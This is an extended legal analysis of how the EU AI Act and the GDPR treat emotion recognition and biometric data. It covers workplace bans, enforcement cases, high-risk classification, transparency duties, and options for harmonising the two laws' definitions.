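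The same distinction between a sign and a feeling applies to faces. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, because software can observe a smile. If the software concludes from the smile that the newsreader is happy, it infers an emotion. To prevent employers from avoiding the ban by changing the label, the Commission treats a system that detects an "angry attitude" as inferring anger.

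The scientific reason for the ban supports this distinction, because anyone can check on a recording whether the newsreader smiled, but not whether she was happy. The concern about unequal power supports it much less. A supermarket that paid its cashiers by the number of times they smiled would put them under much the same pressure as one that paid them by a happiness score, but Article 5(1)(f) would apply only to the second.

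The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so that systems can warn tired drivers and pilots before they cause accidents. But fatigue can look like an emotion. An employee whose eyelids droop in a meeting may be tired or bored, and in the Commission's view employers may not measure boredom unless it creates a danger. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such cases to need individual assessment and adds that the guidelines don't explain whether a mood counts as an emotion.

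Inferring attention raises a similar problem in education. According to the guidelines, an examiner may track where students look to catch cheating, but a school may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Eye-tracking software could easily do both with the same measurements.

The table compares the Commission's interpretation with a literal reading. It assumes that an employer uses each system on its staff, that no exception applies, and that psychological stress is an emotion.

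| System | Commission's guidelines | Literal reading of Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Infers stress from typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Infers stress from the content of messages | Not banned | Banned |
| Predicts resignations from faces, without inferring an emotion | Probably banned | Not banned |
| Counts smiles | Not banned | Not banned |
| Infers happiness from smiles | Banned | Banned |
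| Detects that a driver is tired | Not banned | Not banned |

### Enforcement up to December 2026

An Italian case decided in May 2026 involved the kind of product for which the two readings lead to different results. Myndoor, a Milan-area firm, sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimates employees' stress from the wording of their messages. Employees can choose whether to switch it on. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), a decision of Italy's data protection authority, records that employers could request a weekly report on their staff's average stress. Myndoor produced this report only if at least ten employees were using the plug-in, and only one company had received it.

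The Garante found no violation and imposed no fine, because the company that received the report could not work out which employees it described. But the Garante could not rule out that another employer might identify its employees, particularly in a small workforce. It formally warned Myndoor to prevent employers from learning about their employees' stress, even indirectly. An employer who knows that ten people in a firm of twelve use the plug-in can guess a good deal about their stress from an average. The risk of identification came from the employer's knowledge of its staff, not from any biometric data.

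In its reasoning, the Garante cited Article 5(1)(f) and concluded that employers must not receive information that AI systems have inferred about their staff. Because Myndoor analyses only text, the decision gives some support to the literal reading. The support is weak because the Garante did not discuss the Commission's guidelines, which limit the ban to biometric data, or explain why the ban should cover text.

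The Garante also did not apply the literal reading fully. If the ban covered text, it would apply to any use of the plug-in to infer emotions at work, whoever saw the results, unless the medical exception applied. Yet the Garante welcomed the arrangement under which only the employee sees her score. Its main concern was the employer's access, as in the Commission's unwritten exception for training.

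PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress detection plug-in* (2026) describes the warning as based partly on the AI Act, but the operative part of the decision cites only the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. The code forbids employers from collecting information that is irrelevant to a person's work, and the Garante held that such information includes an employee's emotional state. Italian employers therefore cannot lawfully obtain such stress scores, whichever reading of the AI Act is correct.

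The ban took effect before the AI Act's own supervisory authorities started work, because member states had until August 2025 to appoint them. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of the bans in Article 5, including the ban on emotion inference, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first checks on banned practices. These included checks on the telemarketing industry, where voice analysis would be an obvious thing to look for, but they may not have concerned emotions.

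No fine or court judgment under Article 5(1)(f) appears to have become public by early December 2026. Employers may be obeying the ban, but breaches are also hard for outsiders to notice. NAIH discovered Budapest Bank's voice analysis while handling another case, and the Garante began investigating Myndoor after reading about the product in the press.

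## What the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat as emotion recognition

Outside work and education, the AI Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. The definition of biometric data matters more for this classification than for the ban, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system by its use of such data. A firm that sells anger-scoring software to call centres needs to know whether the definition in Article 3(34) applies as written, or whether Recital 14 adds the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification.

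### Two readings of Recital 14

On the narrow reading, Recital 14 restores the identification condition to the Act's definition of biometric data. Under the recital, the Act's term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, and that would achieve little if the most distinctive part of the GDPR's definition were ignored. This reading would also let companies use the term in the same sense under both laws. But the anger scorer would then probably be neither high-risk nor subject to the duty to tell callers about it.

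On the broad reading, the legislature left the condition out on purpose, and the GDPR helps interpret only the elements that the two definitions share. The drafting history supports this reading, since the Council deleted the condition and the final negotiations weakened the recital's link to the GDPR. It also fits the limited role of recitals. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), the EU's Court of Justice held in 1998 that a recital can't justify departing from a law's provisions, and adding a condition that Article 3(34) doesn't contain would come close to that.

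The recital's next sentence states that biometric data can allow the recognition of emotions, but this supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. A template that identifies a woman by her face may also show that she is smiling. A defender of the narrow reading can therefore accept that some biometric data reveal emotions and still insist that all biometric data must be able to identify someone. The defender will find it harder to explain why the legislature would create a category for emotion recognition systems and then, on that reading, exclude most of them.

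The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, adopt the broad reading in paragraph 125. According to the Commission, the Act's definition omits the GDPR's words on unique identification because the Act is meant to cover systems that use biometric data for more than identifying people or confirming who they are. The Commission had already relied on the broader definition in its guidelines on banned practices, but made the point in a footnote.

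The reasoning in paragraph 125 is thin. The Commission cites Recital 14 in support but doesn't mention that the recital refers to the GDPR's definition, and that reference is the best argument for the narrow reading. The Commission also wrongly describes the words missing from the Act's definition as concerning "the functional use of biometric data". Those words come from Article 4(14) GDPR, which contains a capability test; the purpose test appears only in Article 9(1). The mistake doesn't change the result, because the Act's definition contains neither test.

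In the draft, the Commission also counts voice, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals as behavioural biometrics, so a company could hardly argue that a pulse is too fleeting to be a "characteristic".

The Commission gave businesses until 23 July to suggest changes to the draft guidelines (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so paragraph 125 remains a draft.

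The Commission seems unlikely to reverse its draft position. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". But the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that even final guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice.

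### Five systems under both laws

The Commission's call-centre example closely resembles the electricity company's anger scorer. In the example, software evaluates the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices, and the company uses the results to compile satisfaction statistics or to pass angry callers to a human agent. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, whether or not anyone intends it to identify the customer. Article 9 GDPR probably doesn't apply, because its list doesn't include anger and the company isn't using the voice to identify the caller. It would apply if the company also compared callers' voices with stored voiceprints.

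A smart watch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate is also high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. The Commission understands emotions broadly, and its examples of moods include "curious" and "bored". Article 9 of the GDPR may well also apply, because Häuselmann and colleagues count heart rate as health data, and a long record of low moods could reveal depression. The maker would then normally need the wearer's explicit consent.

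If the data never left the watch, the maker might not be processing any personal data itself, so it might have no duties under the GDPR. It would still be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, which regulates the product as well as its use.

The Commission's concert example is harder to reconcile with the Act's definition of biometric data. Cameras analyse the voices, faces and movements of the audience, and the organiser sends more security staff to any area where the mood is turning aggressive. The Commission considers the system high-risk because it assesses individual people to judge the mood of the crowd. But biometric data must be personal data, and the Commission doesn't explain why the people in the crowd are identifiable. Sharp pictures of faces usually make people identifiable, and numbered seats would make it easier to identify them. A system that measured only the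 total noise from each stand would probably fall outside the definition. Article 9 of the GDPR is unlikely to apply to either version, since the organiser wants to find trouble rather than identify anyone.

In the Commission's example of police body cameras, software analyses a person's gait, posture, movements and face, flags an "aggressive posture" and assesses whether the person is likely to start a fight. The Commission classifies this as emotion recognition because the software infers anger. It could have relied more directly on the Act's reference to intentions, since anger and an intention to fight can each occur without the other.

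Article 9 GDPR doesn't apply to the body cameras, because a separate directive governs how police use personal data to prevent and investigate crime. Article 10 of that directive protects a similar list of sensitive data, but covers biometric data only when police process them to identify someone uniquely. This purpose test would probably exclude the body cameras from Article 10's rule on biometric data as well.

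The draft guidelines do not treat a system that warns drowsy drivers as an emotion recognition system. In the Commission's example, the system tracks the driver's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze, and can stop the car if the driver falls asleep or becomes ill. The Commission also describes a system for testing video games, which tracks the same four things but is high-risk because it infers excitement, anger and frustration. The input is the same, so the classification depends on what the system infers. If the car's software also inferred that the driver was angry, it would be an emotion recognition system.

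Article 9 GDPR is more likely to apply to the car than to the call centre. Detecting drowsiness alone may not reveal much about a driver's health, but detecting a sudden illness almost certainly does. A company that received alerts about sudden illness in named drivers would probably be processing health data.

| System | AI Act, according to the draft | Article 9 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre voice analysis | High-risk | Probably not, unless the company also recognises callers by voice |
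| Mood-tracking watch | High-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results | Probably, if the maker processes heart data or a long mood record |
| Concert crowd monitoring | High-risk, if people in the crowd are identifiable | Probably not |
| Police body cameras that detect aggression | High-risk | No; a separate police directive applies |
| Driver-drowsiness detection | Not emotion recognition | Probably, if a company receives data on illness |

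The two columns often differ because the laws single out different inferences. The AI Act covers emotions and intentions but excludes physical states such as fatigue, whereas the GDPR protects health data but doesn't list emotions. Giving both laws the same definition of biometric data would not remove that difference.

The car's drowsiness detection system may still be high-risk for another reason. Article 6(1) of the Act covers AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated products. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, but the definition still includes systems intended to prevent risks to people's health and safety, which describes drowsiness detection well. For cars, however, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to separate vehicle legislation.

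### Where the GDPR's categories still matter

Under the rules on biometric categorisation, a system is high-risk if it uses people's biometric data, as the Act broadly defines them, to infer "sensitive or protected" characteristics and sorts people accordingly. Recital 54 equates these characteristics with the ones that Article 9(1) GDPR protects as special category data. The GDPR therefore determines which inferences make a system high-risk, but not which biometric data count as input.

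Article 5(1)(g) of the Act bans outright the use of people's biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. This mainly leaves ethnic origin, genetic data and health in the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the examples of software that sorts patients by stage of disease based on how they walk, and airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin.

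The list in Article 9(1) wasn't written for this purpose. It includes biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely, which doesn't fit because it is a kind of processing rather than a characteristic that software could infer about a person. The Commission quotes the whole list but omits this item when it names the characteristics that matter.

Age and gender are not on the list, so inferring them from a face or from typing doesn't make a system high-risk under this entry. In the Commission's examples, an online shop infers customers' gender from their typing to personalise advertisements, and a vending machine estimates whether a buyer is old enough for tobacco. Such systems can still be high-risk for other reasons. For example, border cameras that estimate age and gender may fall under the rules on migration if officials use the estimates to assess the risk travellers pose.

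A single camera could thus be high-risk when it estimates a customer's mood but not when it estimates her age. Yet a wrong age estimate can do her more harm, since it can prevent her from buying something, while a wrong mood estimate may only change the music. The weaker science behind emotion recognition is a better reason than harm for treating the two differently. If the legislature had regulated mood estimates only as biometric categorisation, the high-risk rules would not have covered them either, because Article 9(1) lists neither emotions nor age.

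The GDPR also affects the exemptions. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider assesses this itself, but it must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or interests. Giving a named caller an anger score is almost certainly profiling.

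Under the Commission's May draft, an emotion recognition system might qualify for the exemption, whereas the July guidelines treat all such systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The difference should matter little in practice, although the concert organiser could argue that a system reporting only the mood of a whole stand doesn't profile anyone.

Other ways of avoiding the classification look even less promising. According to the draft, a provider can't avoid it by having a human make the final decision, although human involvement can take a system outside Article 22 GDPR. Splitting the anger scorer into one module that detects a raised voice and another that converts this into an anger score wouldn't work either, because the Commission would assess the modules together. If a supervisory authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

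### What high-risk status requires

The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and most fall on the provider. The firm that sells the anger scorer would have to:

- identify and reduce the risks to callers throughout the product's life;
- use suitable training and test data, for instance covering different accents and ages;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
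- give the electricity company clear instructions and design the software so that people can oversee it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring the product. The electricity company, as deployer, must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the software.

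The Act doesn't specify how accurate an emotion recognition system must be. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to find out what an assessment might involve. They rebuilt the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film's plot changes according to viewers' facial expressions. They then assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, examining two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness.

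The original model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common emotions. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. The researchers also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities *p*ᵢ over the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

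With four emotions, the highest possible entropy is ln 4, or about 1.386, which occurs when the model gives all four the same probability. The original model's entropy was 1.38, so its probabilities were nearly equal, which the accuracy figure alone did not show.

Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model and trained it on more varied pictures:

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
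|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.386) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model exceeded the assessment's minimum accuracy of 60%, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for both areas. It was still less accurate for African-American faces (62%) than for white faces (nearly 70%), and its accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted the result for older people partly because that group is not the installation's main audience, but noted that other uses would require higher accuracy.

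The increase in confidence is also less reassuring than the assessment suggests. If 79% is the average over all the test pictures, the model's average confidence is about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy. A security guard or supervisor who saw the 79% figure would trust the software too much.

Autischer and colleagues stress that passing this assessment doesn't prove compliance with the Act. A provider must complete a formal conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is not an official standard. Systems that follow official "harmonised standards" are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and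 are still developing the rest.

The missing standards matter particularly for emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise the product must be assessed by a "notified body", an outside organisation approved by a member state. The broad definition of biometric data can therefore make an art installation subject to outside assessment. Most other systems in Annex III, including software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, need only an internal check.

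Testing for fairness can also involve special category data under the GDPR. To compare accuracy across ethnic groups, Autischer and colleagues used software to estimate the ethnic group of each person in the pictures. These ethnicity labels are special category data if the people are identifiable, although the emotion labels generally are not. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems.

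### The duty to tell people

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them. This duty covers all biometric categorisation that the Act doesn't ban, including age and gender estimation. A shop that estimates customers' ages from their faces must therefore inform them, even though its system isn't high-risk.

The European Commission considers that the duty to inform people applies whether the system analyses them immediately or later. The duty would have covered Budapest Bank, which analysed its recordings at night. Deployers must give the information clearly and accessibly, no later than when people are first exposed to the system. In the Commission's examples, a pop-up tells players before a game starts that the game will record their faces to capture their emotions, and notices at the entrances to an exhibition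 tell visitors that cameras will estimate their ages. The electricity company could use a recorded message at the start of each call.

Under Article 50(3), the company must tell callers that the system is in use but doesn't have to say why. The GDPR separately requires the company to explain its purposes, and the Commission suggests that companies can sometimes combine the two notices. Informing callers doesn't make the analysis lawful, so a company that copied Budapest Bank's system and added an announcement could still violate the GDPR.

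The duty to inform people doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards, so the police may not have to tell people that a body camera is assessing their aggression. According to the Commission, this exemption applies even if only the general rules on police powers permit the system's use. For the Act's other transparency duties, the police need a law that explicitly authorises them to use a system without disclosure.

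The duty to inform also does not cover private use, because it falls on deployers, and someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. The wearer of a mood-tracking watch therefore does not have to inform a friend whose voice the watch also analyses. The watch's maker may be a deployer if it runs the analysis as a service and decides how to use the results, but probably is not if it only sells the watch.

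### Dates after the 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to its recitals, it postpones the high-risk rules partly because standards were late and partly because member states were late in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the regulation also gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a larger role in enforcement.

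The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This could affect callers, because an untrained supervisor is more likely to treat an anger score as fact.

The following dates apply to the systems discussed here:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
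|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on emotion inference at work and in education, and on inferring certain sensitive characteristics from biometric data |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

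The duty to inform and the requirements for Annex III systems were due to start on the same day, but the amendment postponed the requirements by 16 months. A caller should therefore already hear that software is analysing her emotions, but until December 2027 the AI Act doesn't require its developer to show that the software is accurate.

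## The case for and against one definition in both laws

The electricity company's documents on its anger scorer may use the term "biometric data" in two senses, one for each law. A caller who read them all might think some were false.

A single definition would prevent this, and its supporters can cite the EU's own drafting rules. In 1998, Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed that "identical concepts" should have the same terms, and that new laws should use the same terminology as existing laws in the same field. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, works this way. Several of its provisions refer explicitly to the GDPR's definitions and concepts, according to *DMA and GDPR*, an announcement on the website of Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP. A platform can therefore rely on what courts and authorities have already decided about valid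 consent.

But the drafting rule applies to *identical* concepts. The Digital Markets Act uses the GDPR's concept of consent because it needs exactly that concept, whereas the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition need a category that includes data that cannot identify anyone. The rule implies that different concepts should have different terms, as Parliament proposed in 2023 with "biometrics-based data". Consistency is therefore a good reason to change the term defined in Article 3(34) of the AI Act, but a weak reason to change what the definition covers.

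EU law also had no single concept of biometric data before the AI Act. Sumer and colleagues compared the GDPR with laws on payments, digital identity and border databases. Police and border guards share alerts, for instance on wanted and missing people, through the Schengen Information System database. Its rules on police cooperation and border checks leave behavioural characteristics out of the definition, so the way someone walks does not count. The police cooperation rules also treat DNA profiles as biometric data, whereas the GDPR classifies them as genetic data. The payment services directive does not define biometric data, but it lets customers prove their identity with something they *are*, which may include keystrokes or eye movements. Restoring the identification condition to the AI Act would remove one inconsistency but leave these others in place.

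Sumer and colleagues think some of the differences may be justified, for example between a general law and one written for border control. This defence fits the AI Act less well, because the electricity company must apply the GDPR and the AI Act to the same software on the same call, whereas a border guard rarely has to apply the payments directive. Sumer and colleagues recommend dedicated legislation with a harmonised definition, but they do not propose using the GDPR's. They criticise the identification condition for overlooking data that reveal emotions or ethnicity without identifying anyone. Their call for harmonisation therefore gives little support for bringing the AI Act into line with the GDPR.

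### Companies and authorities that apply both laws

Companies have a more practical reason to want one definition. A firm that has worked out whether it holds biometric data under the GDPR would like to rely on the same answer under the AI Act, and a small firm without lawyers may not notice that the AI Act defines the term differently.

However, restoring the condition would make that answer harder to find. Marshalkin's tests on faces indicate that whether an emotion model's features can identify people depends on the network that computes them. A call centre that buys finished software seldom knows much about that network. It can usually ignore the issue now, but if the condition returned, its duties under the AI Act would depend on a laboratory test that it cannot run, and the result could change whenever the vendor updated the model.

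The two meanings can still cause trouble where a rule mentions biometric data without specifying a purpose, as many national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment do. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Cypriot presidency, proposes replacing the 27 lists with a single EU list. Specifying whether that list includes emotion recognition would help companies more than changing the AI Act.

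Authorities could misunderstand each other too. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government supervises the ban on emotion inference at work, while a separate authority enforces the GDPR. If the agency passed on a case about "biometric data", the GDPR authority might assume that the software could identify people. But the agency can avoid this by describing what the software measures, what it infers and whether it compares anyone with a stored template, since those facts are enough to apply either definition.

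In its report on a public consultation, the EDPB (2026) notes that respondents welcomed its confirmation that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act have equal rank and that their interpretation must be coherent and compatible. Two laws can be compatible without giving every term the same meaning, provided that people can obey both. The electricity company can obey both the GDPR and the AI Act, because neither definition requires anything that the other law forbids.

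### Keeping low-risk products out

A narrow definition would also exempt some products that hardly seem to need strict regulation. Under the AI Act currently, the provider of an app that picks songs to suit its user's mood must meet the same requirements as the provider of software that identifies nervous-sounding claimants for an insurer, even though the app might only choose the wrong song and an error in the insurer's software might lose someone a payout.

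The complaint is fair, but the identification condition would not separate the two products, because either could be exempt or covered depending on the network its developer chose. The risk depends on how someone uses the score, and that use is not part of the definition of biometric data.

Risk levels and exceptions are better suited to this. The AI Act already treats emotion inference more strictly at work and in education than elsewhere. Article 7 also lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. But the exemption in Article 6(3) would rarely help the song app, because it excludes systems that profile people.

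A legislature that wanted to spare the song app could exempt systems that users switch on themselves and whose results nobody else sees. The exemption would need strict limits, because a company could sell the app to individuals and later offer reports to their employers. Myndoor's stress-detection plug-in already gives scores to employees and can give averages to the employer. Even so, an exemption based on who sees the results would match the risk much more closely than one based on whether a voice feature could identify someone.

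### Different laws, different uses of the definition

The main argument for separate definitions is that the laws use them differently. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation concerned with individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly enshrines rights to the protection of personal data. Classifying data as special category data under the GDPR immediately triggers the prohibition in Article 9, but processing biometric data has consequences under the AI Act only when a system uses the data in a particular way, such as to identify people or infer their emotions.

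A broad definition of biometric data is harmless in the AI Act but could be very burdensome in Article 9 of the GDPR. Dictation software, for example, extracts measurements from a voice to turn speech into text, so it may well process biometric data in the AI Act's sense. That does not make it high-risk, since it neither recognises the speaker nor infers a mood. But if the GDPR treated all such measurements as special category data, the software's maker would normally need explicit consent from everyone who spoke into the microphone.

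This argument supports keeping the GDPR's definition out of the AI Act, but not keeping the AI Act's definition out of the GDPR. The GDPR could adopt the AI Act's definition and keep the separate purpose test in Article 9(1). Dictation software would then process biometric data under both laws, but still not special category data. This would give the two laws one definition with fairly small drawbacks. Article 9(4) GDPR allows member states to add their own conditions for biometric data, and those national rules might suddenly cover far more software. The change would also give the electricity company's callers almost no extra protection, because the purpose test would still exclude the anger scorer.

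The other argument for separate definitions is that emotion recognition can harm people it cannot identify. *Don't be so emotional*, an article on the website of the BvD, a German association of data protection officers, discusses software that ranks emergency calls by how frightened the callers sound. Someone in serious danger who stays calm may wait longer than someone with a smaller problem who panics. The delay is just as dangerous whether or not the software could recognise the caller's voice. The AI Act separately lists evaluating emergency calls as high-risk, so this use would remain regulated even under a narrow definition of biometric data. But if a private breakdown service ranked stranded drivers in the same way, the rules on emotion recognition might be the only high-risk rules that applied.

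A defender of the narrow definition could reply that identification causes its own harms, since a face template can link someone's visits to a clinic, a church and a protest. These harms are a good reason for strict rules on identification, and the AI Act has such rules, with their own definitions that require a system to identify people or confirm who they are. Sumer and colleagues point out that the GDPR's purpose test does not fully protect people even from these harms, because an organisation can collect and store images for one purpose and the police may later use them for another.

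### Three designs for the call centre

The legislature could restore the identification condition to the AI Act, keep the two definitions, or add emotion data to the list in Article 9 GDPR. The table applies each option to the anger scorer, which analyses callers without using their voices to identify them. It is based on the assumptions that the pitch and volume figures cannot identify anyone and that the Commission is right to limit the ban on emotion inference at work to biometric data.

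| | Restore the condition | Keep two definitions | Add emotion data to Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell callers about the analysis? | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under both laws |
| Must the vendor meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company need callers' explicit consent? | Article 9 does not require it | Article 9 does not require it | In practice, yes |
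| Does the AI Act ban using the software to rate agents? | No | Yes | Yes |

Restoring the condition would benefit vendors of simple emotion recognition products, though perhaps not vendors whose products use large speech models. Callers would keep the GDPR's protection, which was enough to stop Budapest Bank's voice analysis. But the GDPR mainly regulates the organisation that uses the data, so a vendor that only sells software has few duties under it. Callers would therefore lose the only rules that require someone to test the product before it goes on sale.

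Agents could lose more, because the ban that protects them might no longer cover the software. The ban would still apply on a literal reading of Article 5(1)(f), which does not mention biometric data, but employers would have a strong incentive to test the Commission's reading in court. The ban on inferring people's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data uses the same definition, so it would not cover software that infers a stranger's sexual orientation from facial features too crude to identify him. The GDPR would still protect him if he was identifiable by other means, because Article 9 also covers data about sexual orientation.

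The legislature could prevent these losses by restoring the condition and using another term for data that cannot identify anyone, as Parliament did in 2023. "Biometric data" would then have one meaning in both laws, and callers and agents would keep their protection. This is the best version of the proposal for a shared definition, but it would only make the vocabulary clearer, without improving protection or reducing duties.

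If the laws **keep both definitions**, callers still won't always have a right to refuse, because the company can argue under Article 6 GDPR that its legitimate interests outweigh theirs. Companies will still have to work with two meanings of "biometric data", and providers of low-risk products will still bear costs that may be out of proportion to the risk.

**Adding emotion data to Article 9** would give callers the most protection. The company could no longer rely on its commercial interests and would need explicit consent, so a caller could refuse the analysis without giving a reason. The change would also extend the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on special category data to emotion data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that this ban applies even if the platform has a valid exception under Article 9. If a platform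 inferred that a user was lonely, it could not use this to target ads at her, even with her consent.

The disadvantage is that people often record emotions without special software. If an agent typed "customer was furious" into a complaint file, the company would be processing emotion data and might need the customer's explicit consent to keep the note. Glasses that tell an autistic employee that a colleague seems annoyed would raise a similar problem, because the emotions they infer are the colleague's. Developers would also need an exception for the recordings they use to train emotion models. The legislature could limit the new category to emotions that software infers, which would exclude the agent's note but not the glasses.

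This design would leave Article 4(14) GDPR as it is, so the two laws would still not share a definition of biometric data. The definition would matter less, however, because Article 9 would apply to an inferred emotion whether or not the voice could identify anyone. That is an advantage over harmonising the definitions, which would leave the purpose test in place. But the design would require explicit consent for song apps as well as anger scores, and Article 9 does not distinguish between them by risk.

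All three designs still require personal data, so none would protect callers nobody could identify, such as those on a survey line that took no names, hid phone numbers and deleted the audio immediately.

### Whether the AI Act makes emotion data sensitive under the GDPR

BvD's article suggests that the AI Act has already influenced the GDPR. It accepts that the input to emotion recognition software is special category data only if the processing allows unique identification, which has to be assessed case by case. But it argues that the AI Act now strengthens the conclusion that the input qualifies, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems as making inferences from biometric data.

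The argument depends on treating two meanings of "biometric data" as the same. The anger scorer uses biometric data as the AI Act defines it, but that does not show that pitch and volume could identify a caller. Even if they could, the purpose test in Article 9(1) of the GDPR would still exclude them.

The legislative history also gives BvD's argument little support. The AI Act amended nine other EU laws, as its full title shows, but not the GDPR. After three years of negotiations about emotion recognition, the legislature could have added emotions to Article 9 of the GDPR. That it didn't is only weak evidence of what it intended, because it may have wanted to avoid reopening the GDPR.

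The AI Act can still influence how authorities apply the GDPR's ordinary rules. When an authority weighs a company's interest in anger scores against the interests of its callers, it can consider that the legislature classified emotion recognition as high-risk and had serious doubts about the science. A company will also find it hard to argue that such a system needs no impact assessment. In an early example, the Italian authority cited the AI Act's ban when it warned Myndoor, but based the warning on data protection law. This influence could bring the result under Article 6 close to what Article 9 would require. But each authority can decide how much weight to give the Act, so callers in one country may be better protected than those in another.

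### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. According to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the EDPB stressed in December 2024 that clarification was needed. In November 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, an EU official said that the guidelines would not be postponed until after the pending amendments to the two laws and that a draft would follow in the coming months (Bertuzzi (2026), *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). No draft appears to have come out by early December.

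The guidelines may not settle the meaning of biometric data in any case. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė told a conference in Dublin that the planned contents included transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. Roccia does not mention definitions. The authorities intend to give concrete examples, and a call-centre system would be a good one. They could explain that the GDPR helps interpret the elements that both definitions share, and that the identification condition is not one of them. The Commission took this view of the condition in paragraph 125 of its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The EDPB's agreement would make it more persuasive, though only the Court of Justice could make it binding.

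### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It is separate from the amendment to the AI Act adopted in July 2026. Under the change most relevant to emotion recognition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that "cannot identify the natural person" by means it is reasonably likely to use (quoted in Council of European Dentists, 2026). The information would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

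Because the AI Act takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR, this change would have affected emotion recognition without any amendment to the Act. Suppose the electricity company sent an analytics firm only pitch and volume figures, labelled with random call numbers, and kept the list linking those numbers to accounts. Under the proposal, the figures would probably not be personal data for the firm, and therefore not biometric data for it under either law. They would still be biometric data for the electricity company under the AI Act. The Act does not specify whose position decides whether the software is an emotion recognition system, so the firm could argue that it had not developed one. One risk of a shared definition is therefore that a change made for one law can weaken another without anyone having considered the effect.

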